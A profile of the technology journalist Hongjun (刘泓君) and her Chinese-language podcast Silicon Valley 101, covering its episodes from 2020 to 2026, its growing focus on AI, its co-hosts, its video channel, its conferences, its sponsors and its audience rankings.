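# Hongjun (泓君), technology journalist and founder of the podcast Silicon Valley 101

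## From journalism to a podcast of one's own, 2020

Hongjun (泓君) is a Chinese-language technology journalist and the founder of Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), a podcast of long interviews about technology and business. The first episode came out on 10 February 2020, according to the podcast's *Episode Archive* on Fireside. Many episodes are about Silicon Valley, but the podcast also covers subjects well beyond it. The archive for the summer of 2025 lists episodes on AI agents, gene editing, American drug prices and the troubles of the sportswear brand Lululemon.

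She works under more than one name. The podcast's description of itself uses only 泓君. The podcast directory Pod Engine lists 泓君Jane as host of an April 2025 episode on diversity policies in the United States, for which she interviewed Simon Luo, a postdoc at Stanford, and 钟思骋, then a doctoral student at Yeshiva University. Her full name, 刘泓君 (Liu Hongjun), and her title of founder and CEO appear in *《硅谷 101》创始人刘泓君：AI行业正从Token Maxing转向Token Efficient* (2026), a report by the financial news site Sina Finance (新浪财经) on an event in New York.

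The only clue to her earlier work is the word 媒体人 (literally "media person") in the podcast's description of her. This loose term covers reporters, editors and presenters, so it is consistent with a career in journalism but does not specify her role. The description names no employer, post or date, so little of her working life before 2020 is clear.

### How the show describes itself

The practical half of the same short text, which Pod Engine reproduces, describes Silicon Valley 101 as an in-depth interview programme that Hongjun started and a technology podcast about the newest technology, knowledge and ideas. The Chinese verb for "started" is 发起, "to initiate", which leaves open whether anyone helped her.

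The first half is closer to a manifesto. It begins with failure, betrayal and being misunderstood, then says that the "spiritual leaders" of Silicon Valley have never been perfect, and that they are scientists, creators and people of action with their own values. Most of the 2020 episodes are not character studies of founders, as a literal reading would suggest. The directory's copy dates from 2025 or later, so the wording may be newer than the show, though two episodes from June 2020 already mentioned a Silicon Valley "spirit" in their titles.

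### The first season

Eighteen episodes, numbered 9 to 26 and averaging about 41 minutes, came out between 8 April and 10 August 2020. The archive gives each a title and a line or two of description but doesn't name a host, so Hongjun's part in any single episode is inferred from her having started the show.

The subjects are typical of business news. Ten of the eighteen titles contain a question, often a financial one, such as why a price moved or why one company is cutting jobs when its rival is not. This is consistent with a background in business reporting, but it is weak evidence for one, since anybody starting a show about Silicon Valley that spring would have found the same stories in the newspapers.

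The episode of 22 April, on short sellers, shows the approach well. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they profit when a price falls. Some also publish investigations of the companies they bet against. The episode was prompted by Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain listed in the United States, which had recently admitted fabricating about half of its sales revenue. According to its description, the episode tells the story behind the bet against Luckin and explains how short sellers operate. The title places the case in a longer history, with a question about what had changed after ten years of combat between short sellers and US-listed Chinese companies. The description dates the start of the short sellers' concentrated attacks to 2010.

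The technology news site TechNode held a webinar on the same subject the following evening, 23 April, and reported on it in *Beware high tech China hustle* (2020). Michael Norris, a TechNode contributor who also led research and strategy at AgencyChina, argued that Luckin was part of a wider problem. American investors know much less about Chinese technology companies than the managers do, and a dishonest manager can exploit the gap. The webinar's speakers thought short sellers helped counter this kind of fraud. The podcast's description is more neutral about short sellers and focuses more on how they work.

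An episode on oil followed a week later. On 20 April the price of the May futures contract for West Texas Intermediate, the main American grade of crude, had settled at about minus 37 dollars a barrel, which the episode's description calls unique in the history of oil futures. The 32-minute episode covered how oil futures trading works and how that allows a price to go below zero. A trader who holds such a contract until it expires has to take delivery of real oil. In April 2020 the pandemic had destroyed much of the demand for fuel, and storage space was running out. Traders who held expiring contracts and had nowhere to put the oil paid others to take the contracts.

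The podcast took a similar approach to house prices on 16 July, asking in the episode's title whether the economists had been wrong. According to the description, American house prices fell 10% in the recession of the early 1990s and 30% in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The episode's questions were why prices were holding up in the 2020 downturn and what was peculiar about prices in Silicon Valley.

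The first season also regularly compared China and the United States. An episode on 6 May discussed why live streaming had not caught on in America as it had in China, and compared the business of internet celebrities in the two countries. On 28 May the show discussed why Uber was making mass layoffs while Didi, its Chinese counterpart, had not yet done so, and where each company would look for a second source of growth. The comparison is sensible because the two firms were in much the same business and faced the same pandemic, so a difference in layoffs points to something in the companies or their markets. An episode on 31 July covered Chinese-language gaming's interest in markets abroad, and concluded that India was growing fast but brought in little revenue and should not be a high priority for game companies.

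Guests are hard to identify from the archive, but two cases are fairly clear. The episode of 8 April is about a cannabis grower who had worked for legalisation in California, and its title is in the first person: how I grow cannabis legally in both China and the United States. In mid-May the show released two episodes on consecutive days, each more than half an hour long, about American universities on the edge of failure. The first drew on guests' first-hand experience of a system in which teaching had stopped, hiring had frozen and research had stalled. The second covered the economic, cultural and historical causes.

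Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, was also the subject of two episodes, on 21 and 23 June. These are the ones that fit the manifesto, and both titles mention a return of the Silicon Valley spirit. The first episode discussed why people regarded Dorsey as the figure in the Valley most like Steve Jobs. The second compared Dorsey with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook on social platforms, philanthropy and cryptocurrency. The comparison on social platforms was topical because in late May Twitter had put fact-checking labels on posts by President Trump, and Zuckerberg had said publicly that Facebook should not act as an arbiter of truth.

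The season covers technology less than the show's name suggests. An episode on 3 June came after SpaceX's first crewed flight and looked at how companies make a business out of space. The 1 July episode was about artificial intelligence in drug development. Its description repeats a comparison common in Silicon Valley at the time, that AI drug companies resembled the early self-driving car industry. That comparison could be encouraging or a warning, since self-driving firms had raised a lot of money well before they had much to sell.

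The longest of the eighteen episodes, at 56 minutes, came out on 24 July and covered GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could handle a variety of text tasks. Chen and Chokshi (2020) discussed the same model five days later in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They said that the GPT-3 paper had been released in late May and that private access to the model was recent. Both episodes therefore appeared about two months after the paper, when people were excited about what they could do with GPT-3. The Silicon Valley 101 description contains a prediction that the technology will have a profound influence for the next five to ten years, or longer. This forecast is loose but has held up, and it came more than two years before ChatGPT brought such models to a mass public.

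On 10 August, four days after Trump signed executive orders against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, the podcast released an episode on whether a ban would be unconstitutional, listed as number 26 in the 硅谷101 archive. The episode's description is sceptical of the case for the ban, answering "Not necessarily!" to the question of whether there is really evidence for it.

The title cites as a precedent the victory of Sany, a Chinese maker of heavy machinery, over President Obama. In 2012 Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Sany executives, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Ralls sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government had denied it due process by not letting it see and answer the unclassified evidence. The win was narrower than the title implies, because the court did not rule that Obama had been wrong about the security risk.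 But the ruling does explain why the episode's description turns immediately to the question of evidence.

On 20 September, a federal court temporarily blocked the action against WeChat, and the administration said it would challenge the ruling, according to the Benton Institute's *The WeChat ban vs. the First Amendment*. By then, freedom of speech had become the prominent constitutional argument, a different ground from the one on which Ralls had won.

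## What the podcast has covered and how often it appears

The WeChat episode of August 2020 was number 26, and number 239 came out on 12 June 2026. The basic form looks much the same in both years, with a host and one or more guests talking in Chinese about a single question. The clearest change is that episodes have become longer. Sixteen episodes from August to December 2025 in the 硅谷101 archive average about 68 minutes, compared with about 41 for the 2020 season, and thirteen of them are longer than any episode from that season. Most of this increase had happened by late 2023, when the average was about 64 minutes.

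The show notes are long too. Apple Podcasts' *Technology* reproduces the notes for two episodes from May and June 2026, both hosted by Hongjun. Each set starts with a few paragraphs on the episode's question, then names the host and guests and gives a running order with more than twenty timestamps. Further reading, explanations of technical terms and production credits follow.

Many guests work in the field under discussion. In August 2025, Cong Le (丛乐) discussed the origins of the paper on CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, and the patent dispute that followed. In July 2025, Xiao Feng (肖风), who runs the cryptocurrency company HashKey, discussed Hong Kong's new licences for stablecoins. These guests know their subject well, but some have a financial interest in it. Other episodes draw on ordinary experience. In one from January 2025, four students talked about how they use AI and how it affects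 their thinking.

A few episodes drop the interview or add something to it. In February 2025 the podcast released a three-minute call for listeners' recordings about AI, and a month later it released fifteen stories as a single episode, according to the 硅谷101 archive. A year earlier the team had tried at least ten AI tools for making media, and the title of the resulting episode says they went back to a library of licensed material.

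### Pace of publication

Dividing the number of days between two episodes by the difference in their episode numbers gives the average time between episodes.

| Episodes | Period | Average days per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 26 | April to August 2020 | 7.3 |
| 26 to 122 | August 2020 to September 2023 | 11.8 |
| 122 to 179 | September 2023 to February 2025 | 9.0 |
| 179 to 218 | February to December 2025 | 8.0 |
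| 218 to 239 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 8.6 |

The podcast began at roughly one episode a week, slowed down for about three years and then returned to nearly its original pace. The average time between episodes doesn't show whether it published less often throughout the slow years or took a long break. The slow period was over by the autumn of 2023, since episodes 122 to 137 came out about 8.4 days apart.

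The episode numbers are a slightly rough guide to the podcast's output. The 硅谷101 archive has no title for number 133, and the call for recordings is unnumbered. The archive's total, which has reached at least 247, includes everything in the feed, not just full-length programmes.

Because its episodes are longer, the podcast now produces more audio than it did when it published most often. It released about 39 minutes a week in 2020 and about 59 in late 2025. These figures don't measure audience size.

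### How much of it is about AI

This report compares two full pages of the archive, sixteen episodes each, to check whether AI's share of episodes has grown. The first page covers episodes 11 to 26, from 2020, and the second covers episodes 203 to 218, from 2025. Each episode is grouped by the main subject of its title and description, so a passing mention of AI does not put it in the AI group. That group includes episodes on AI models, products and uses, the data centres that run the models, and robots.

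| Main subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 2 | 7 |
| Finance, investment and property | 4 | 2 |
| Internet platforms, media and games | 5 | 1 |
| Transport and space | 3 | 0 |
| Universities | 2 | 0 |
| Health and biology | 0 | 3 |
| Consumer brands, restaurants and management | 0 | 3 |

AI's share of episodes rose from an eighth to nearly half, though the size of the rise depends on which episodes count as being about AI. Excluding the three robot episodes lowers the 2025 count from seven to four. Including the episodes on gene editing and on ultrasound alternatives to brain implants, whose descriptions also mention AI, raises it to nine.

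Sixteen episodes is a small sample. If nine AI episodes were split at random across the two pages, a split at least as uneven as two to seven would occur about one time in nine. But the rest of 2025 supports the same conclusion. By the same rule, 18 of the 42 numbered episodes from 6 January to 14 December, including those in the spring and summer lists, are about AI (43%).

The share of episodes about AI also changes with the news. The nine episodes from 13 September to 19 November 2023 covered subjects such as electric cars, Formula 1, start-ups in the Middle East and court rulings on cryptocurrency, and none was mainly about AI. After the crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, eight of the next fourteen episodes were about AI.

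AI has become the podcast's largest single subject, but the show still covers other topics. In late 2025 these included hair loss, trading cards and why Japanese restaurant chains draw queues in China. On 29 December a presenter other than Hongjun hosted an episode on Hyrox, a race that alternates one-kilometre runs with strength exercises. The episode notes, which Apple Podcasts' *科技* reproduces, mention AI only in a question about what people get from physical events that AI can't yet enter.

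### OpenAI, chips and the cost of computing

As with the 2020 episodes, the archive lists no host for those from 2023 to 2025, so Hongjun's part in them is uncertain. Its tags often include people's names, probably those of the guests.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. The podcast had released an episode about the crisis by 22 November, told mainly from the viewpoint of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member. A second episode, tagged with the names 周载南 and 张璐, followed on 17 December. It covered the structure that had made the crisis possible, in which a non-profit's board controlled a commercial company.

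The December episode discussed other non-profits in search of an alternative. According to its description in the 硅谷101 archive, Wikipedia's governance could be a model for choosing board members more openly, and Wikipedia, the Linux Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation had all fought Microsoft directly.

The comparison is useful but has limits. Wikipedia has many volunteers who can vote for some of its parent foundation's trustees, and OpenAI had no comparable group of voters. Microsoft had also competed with the other three, but it was OpenAI's main investor. A non-profit that depends on a company's money and computers is in a weaker position than one that only has to outlast the company's product.

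The episode of 28 March 2024 was closer to the science. The guest was Tian Yuandong (田渊栋), then a researcher at Meta. According to the episode description, all his research comes down to the question of how neural networks work. The title also lists the transformer, the design behind most large language models, as a topic. A transformer processes text by calculating how much each piece should draw on the others. Tian's question remained a research problem because engineers can specify that procedure exactly and still not know why a trained network gives a particular answer.

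The episode of 5 February 2025 was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable open model had set off a sharp fall in chip maker Nvidia's shares. Its main question was why the shares had fallen if open models would encourage more AI start-ups and so increase demand for Nvidia's chips. The episode's tags include 陈羽北.

Both reactions make some sense. If a model needs fewer chips, a developer can spend less on it. But cheaper models attract more users and uses, so total demand can rise even as the cost of each task falls. Investors in January were worried about the first effect, while the podcast's description is closer to the second. By the autumn of 2025, spending on data centres was large enough for the podcast to make two episodes about it, which suggests that the second effect, or something else that raises demand, was stronger.

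According to the title of the first, on 30 October, American economic growth depended entirely on AI data centres. The description makes the weaker claim that a very few technology companies, together with large financial firms, were having a disproportionate effect on the economy. The second, on 20 November, was about where the money came from and whether a bubble was forming, and also covered six ways around the electricity shortage.

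Much of that second episode was about cryptocurrency miners. Miners run warehouses full of computers to earn new coins, so they already have sites with cooling and big power connections. An AI company that would otherwise wait years for a connection can rent or buy one of these sites. The tags include CoreWeave, which began in cryptocurrency mining and now rents out computing power for AI.

### Digital money

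The podcast regularly devoted episodes to cryptocurrency. An 89-minute episode on 4 March 2025, tagged with 刘锋 and 民道, examined Tether, which the episode's title describes as the most profitable company in the world per employee. Tether issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay at one dollar. Customers buy tokens with dollars, and Tether invests most of the money in assets such as US government debt. It keeps all the interest, so its profits can grow very large with hardly any extra staff.

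The episode's larger question was about power. According to its description, a system that grows big enough can start to act as a check on its regulators as well as being regulated by them. This is plausible for Tether because a forced sale of its reserves could disturb the market for government debt. But the reserves also give regulators power over the company, because much of its wealth is held in the American financial system.

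Nine days later, the podcast released a 1-hour-43-minute episode on MicroStrategy, a software company that had turned itself into a vehicle for holding bitcoin. The title describes the company's method as a capital game of issuing shares at a premium. For example, suppose a company has 100 shares and 100 dollars of bitcoin, but the shares trade at two dollars each. If it sells 50 new shares for 100 dollars and buys more bitcoin, it has 150 shares and 200 dollars of bitcoin, so the bitcoin behind each share has risen from 1 dollar to 1.33. The gain comes from the new buyers, and the method stops working when they will no longer pay the premium.

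### Two episodes with Hongjun as host

The two sets of notes from 2026 cover Hongjun's own programmes in more detail. On 25 May she interviewed the three founders of Creao, a Silicon Valley AI company, about "harness engineering". A harness here is the system around an AI model that gives it tools, tests its work and feeds the results back to it. When something goes wrong, the engineers try to fix the system, not just the individual mistake.

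The founders said that AI wrote 99% of their company's code, that the team released new versions three to eight times a day, and that a product process that had taken six weeks now took one day. They also said that removing the product manager had made the team faster, and that junior engineers adapted more easily than senior ones. However, the founders have an AI business to promote, and their company is young enough to have rebuilt its whole architecture in two weeks. The running order also includes large companies, where compliance rules and the number of staff make such changes harder.

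The 12 June episode was about whether data centres in space make economic sense. Hongjun's guests were Lewis Hong, a partner at Aris Fund and former SpaceX executive, and 刘冰雁, described in the notes as a rocket enthusiast. SpaceX, which was about to list its shares, estimated in its prospectus that its total potential market was 28.5 trillion dollars, more than 90% of it from AI. It warned that slow growth in Earth's electricity supply would hold that market back, and proposed putting computers in orbit, where solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time.

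The programme concluded that space data centres are possible in theory but do not yet pay. Counting only fuel, it estimated that the project would pay for itself in two months. At a launch price of 200 dollars a kilogram, it would take two years just to break even, and the guests then added a 40% margin for worn-out chips and other losses. According to the running order, the project makes financial sense only at 10 to 20 dollars a kilogram.

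Cooling is one of the technical obstacles. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. 刘冰雁 explained that the radiators have to run hot because the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law). Raising a radiator from 300 to 360 kelvin, for example, roughly doubles the heat it gives off. The chips can't run that hot, and one solution discussed on the programme was a heat pump, which moves heat from the chips to a hotter radiator.

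Listeners corrected the episode's claim that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, burns kerosene. It burns liquid methane. The podcast's team thanked them in the notes and explained that the two-month figure was still correct because it depended on the solar panels' output and the rocket's efficiency, regardless of the fuel.

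## Co-hosts, the video channel, live events and the company

Hongjun hosted both of those 2026 programmes, but other people also present episodes of the podcast. The company behind it, which uses the English name Valley101, now also makes videos, publishes a separate edition of the podcast for China and organises a conference in Silicon Valley.

### Chen Qian and the other hosts

Hongjun's main partner is Chen Qian (陈茜), who appears as Qian Chen in English. The two hosted an episode about SpaceX's Starship rocket on 14 June 2024. The credits in 硅谷101's *E155|马斯克太空梦进度条70%,聊聊星舰的四次发射与SpaceX Mafia* (2024) list Hongjun as founder of Silicon Valley 101 and head of the podcast, and Chen as co-founder and head of video. "Head" here translates 主理人, a loose word for the person who runs a brand, shop or show, which implies responsibility for the whole product, not just for presenting it.

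Qian Chen is a former TV reporter for the business channel CNBC and has a master's degree in data journalism from Stanford, according to a speaker profile from CES, the Las Vegas technology fair. A directory profile on The Org lists earlier jobs at Phoenix TV and Wall Street Multimedia, and Chen's current position as co-founder and chief operating officer of Valley101. It gives a 2019 start date for the CNBC job but no end date, so it is unclear how much Chen's work for CNBC and Valley101 overlapped.

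The podcast's own description mentions no co-founder, most likely because Hongjun started the podcast and Chen later helped found the company around it. Neither profile gives a date for Chen's arrival.

The Starship episode came eight days after the rocket's fourth test flight, which ended in a soft landing in the Indian Ocean. It covered that flight, then the first three, which had all ended in explosions, and then how many rockets SpaceX could afford to lose at $100 million each. According to its title, Elon Musk's space dream is 70% complete. The last third was about companies started by former SpaceX employees and about hardware founders trained by SpaceX and Tesla.

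The guest was Lewis Hong, who had discussed Starship in episode 106 and returned in June 2026 for the programme on data centres in space. Hong has appeared at least three times and is the closest the podcast has to a regular rocket expert.

麻花 hosted the December 2025 episode on Hyrox. The Apple Podcasts notes describe 麻花 as a contributing researcher for Silicon Valley 101 and list Hongjun as supervising producer (监制). On the Starship episode, which Hongjun co-hosted, someone credited as Holiday was supervising producer and also wrote the show notes. AMEI did the post-production on both episodes, which were eighteen months apart, and 朱婕 handled operations on the later one.

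It is less certain that 刘一鸣 (Liu Yiming) has been a host. Pod Engine's automatic summary names Liu as the host of the episode on the company Rocket Lab, with the rocket scientist 陈亮 and the financier 黎竹岩 as guests. The 硅谷101 archive, which dates the episode to 22 April 2025, names no host. Pod Engine also lists Liu as co-host of the previous episode, on tariffs, but that summary names He Bi as both interviewer and interviewee, so it contains at least one mistake. Two credits in a row make it likely that Liu presented for the podcast that spring, though they are weaker evidence than a credit in the show's own notes.

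### The China edition

Rephonic's podcast database entry, *硅谷101|中国版*, credits the China edition to 泓君Jane. The edition's description keeps the lines about imperfect spiritual leaders but includes more about Hongjun than the main podcast's does. It gives her full name, describes her as a media person based in the United States, and explains that she started the show to hear from people who had lived through events or worked on the front line of an industry. That purpose describes the 2020 episodes better than the manifesto does.

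In early 2026 the China edition had 224 episodes and the main podcast had about 234, so most episodes probably appear in both. Neither podcast's description explains why the company keeps both.

In January 2026 the China edition carried a three-hour New Year live broadcast, recut by the team into three episodes on AI, self-driving cars and American shares. In the self-driving episode, the speakers discussed two recent events. A Tesla owner had driven across the United States without once taking over from the car's software, while a power cut in San Francisco had knocked out traffic lights and left Waymo's driverless cars stuck in the road. They discussed whether the different outcomes were chance or a result of the two companies' different technical approaches.

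### The video channel

The video channel has its own head and makes its own programmes rather than filming the podcast. CES describes the podcast and the video programme as the company's two flagship shows, and The Org mentions explainer videos and documentaries. In an explainer, unlike an hour-long interview, the presenter makes the argument with a script and pictures, and an expert may appear for only a few sentences. Chen's television experience suits this work.

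The channel's start date is not on record. Chen's credit as head of video shows that it existed by June 2024, and the team's trial of AI media tools early that year suggests that the team was making videos somewhat earlier. The credit doesn't show who appears on screen, and no source describes a specific role for Hongjun in the video work.

The podcast is also on YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili, where listeners can find it by searching for 硅谷101播客 ("Silicon Valley 101 podcast"). A YouTube view may therefore be for either show.

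### The conferences

Silicon Valley 101 announced its first AI conference for 19 October 2024 at the Plug and Play Tech Center in Sunnyvale, California, and expected 500 to 700 people. A year later, Valley101's *Alignment 2025* (2025) announced the company's second annual summit and said that tickets for the first had sold out early, though this doesn't show how many people attended.

The second summit was in the same building on Sunday 5 October 2025, and the company planned for around 1,000 people. Valley101 and someone listed as Jackie F. co-hosted it. Hongjun's role is not stated, though as founder she presumably had a say in the event.

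The agenda, reproduced on the technology events calendar Gary's Guide (2025), had eight discussion sessions and a start-up contest. The first session was about what the organisers called the "San Francisco Consensus", the belief among some technology leaders that AI will transform everything within three to six years. The organisers contrasted this with the view that making language models larger had stopped bringing worthwhile gains, and asked where research should go next. Other sessions covered AI agents, models that work with sound and video, medicine, education and cryptocurrency.

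Two of the sessions were built around a disagreement. One was about robots. Many Silicon Valley investors were sceptical of them while Asian markets were developing quickly, and the organisers wanted to know why the two camps saw the same technology so differently. The session extended the podcast's long-running comparison of China and America to a wider region. In the other, a venture capitalist, who backs private companies, and a hedge fund investor, who trades in public markets, debated which of them had the better opportunities in AI.

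The announced speakers included Mu Li, a founder of the voice AI company Boson AI; Jiantao Jiao, a director at Nvidia; Zheng Wen of OpenAI; and Sean Liu of the venture capital firm Founders Fund. The educator Esther Wojcicki was due to speak on whether children will still need schools. Most of the speakers came from companies that build or invest in AI, as do many of the podcast's guests.

The start-up contest was new that year. According to the rules, which Valley101 published separately under the same title, judges would choose six finalists by 30 September. Technical innovation counted for 30% of the score, market potential and the team for 25% each, and the business model for 20%. A team needed at least one full-time founder and either a basic working product or a clear plan for one. Each finalist had ten minutes to present and five for questions, and paid for its own travel to California.

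The organisers were inconsistent about the prize. In the summit announcement they promised investment on the spot, but in the contest rules they offered only "equity investment interest" from the investors present, which does not commit anyone to invest. Valley101 published all this before the event, so it is evidence only of what the company planned.

### Sources of income

The company has disclosed some of its sources of income but not the amounts. For the 2025 summit, it offered exhibition booths and sponsorship packages and sold tickets, which Gary's Guide listed at $169.

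Valley101 named thirteen exhibitors and sponsors, including Alibaba Cloud, Morgan Stanley and the robot maker Flexiv, but did not say which had paid for sponsorship and which only had a booth. Another was Boson AI, whose founder also spoke at the event. Such overlaps are common at technology conferences, but they matter more when the organiser is a news business that covers the same companies.

The podcast also takes sponsorship. Rephonic's *硅谷101* reproduces the description of a February 2026 episode, which begins by naming 百融云创 (Bairong), a Chinese AI company, as the sponsor. The episode was about a sharp fall in software shares after Anthropic released a set of AI tools for legal, financial and sales work, and about what would be left for employees and managers to do. Bairong sells AI to businesses, so it has an obvious interest in that subject, but the sponsorship is disclosed and listeners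 can take it into account.

### Hongjun as chief executive

On 20 July 2026 Hongjun chaired a panel at a private event in New York on business, AI and cooperation between China and the United States. Sina Finance (新浪财经), which held the event with the China General Chamber of Commerce in the US, introduced her as the founder and CEO of Silicon Valley 101. She said that big technology companies had recently judged engineers by how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) they used, and that this had become too expensive. She said it was cheaper to build groups of agents on strong Chinese open models, with a model such as Claude Fable 5 on top. Sina's text comes from shorthand notes that the speakers had not reviewed, so the wording is approximate.

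Her title fits with Chen's as chief operating officer. The 2024 credits list a different division of work, with Hongjun in charge of the podcast and Chen of video. Hongjun was still hosting episodes a month before the New York event, so she has kept up the journalism alongside the management.

### Size of the audience

The company's own subscriber figures are imprecise. CES's profile of Chen, online by February 2025, lists more than 3 million subscribers worldwide for the podcast and video combined. By September 2025, Valley101 was claiming more than 4 million. The audience was probably growing, but "more than 3 million" could mean 3.1 or 3.9 million, so the growth rate is unknown. The total probably combines several platforms, in which case anyone who follows the company on two of them is counted twice.

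The contest announcement makes a bolder claim of more than 10 million views per episode, without naming a show or platform. At the podcast's 2025 release rate, that would be over 400 million plays a year, which is hard to believe for a Chinese-language interview programme. The figure may refer to the most popular videos.

Apple's podcast charts are independent of the company, but they rank a show against others in one country and category at one moment and don't give its audience size. The table combines the technology charts on Apple Podcasts with the Apple rankings that Rephonic collected. All the positions date from the first half of 2026, though not from the same day. A dash means only that neither source gives a position.

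| Country or region | Main podcast | China edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2 | 27 |
| Laos | 6 | – |
| Papua New Guinea | 7 | – |
| Mainland China | – | 14 |
| Canada | 20 | – |
| Australia | 24 | 143 |
| United States | 32 | 211 |
| United Kingdom | 32 | – |
| Italy | 50 | – |
| Indonesia | – | 61 |
| France | 67 | – |
| Germany | – | 243 |

Silicon Valley 101's most impressive result was in Hong Kong, where in about January 2026 it ranked second, behind the interview show of the Chinese entrepreneur Luo Yonghao (罗永浩) and ahead of the popular American podcasts All-In and Acquired. The Hyrox episode ranked fifth in a list of individual episodes, so listeners there did not follow the show only for AI.

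Apple Podcasts ranked the show sixth in Laos in May 2026 and seventh in Papua New Guinea in June, but these rankings mean much less because a few listeners can move a show far up the chart in such small markets. Its 32nd place in the United States may well represent more listeners than either, because it competes there with nearly every large technology podcast in English.

Listeners in Hong Kong or Australia can follow either of the two editions, so neither edition's rank reflects the podcast's whole following there.

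Listeners' ratings are good but not exceptional. The main podcast averages 4.2 out of 5 from about 1,500 ratings, and the China edition averages 4.0 from about 1,000. One reviewer of the China edition praised the host for drawing out the central question layer by layer. Another gave it one star, complaining that a guest who discussed brain–computer interfaces had no background in neuroscience.
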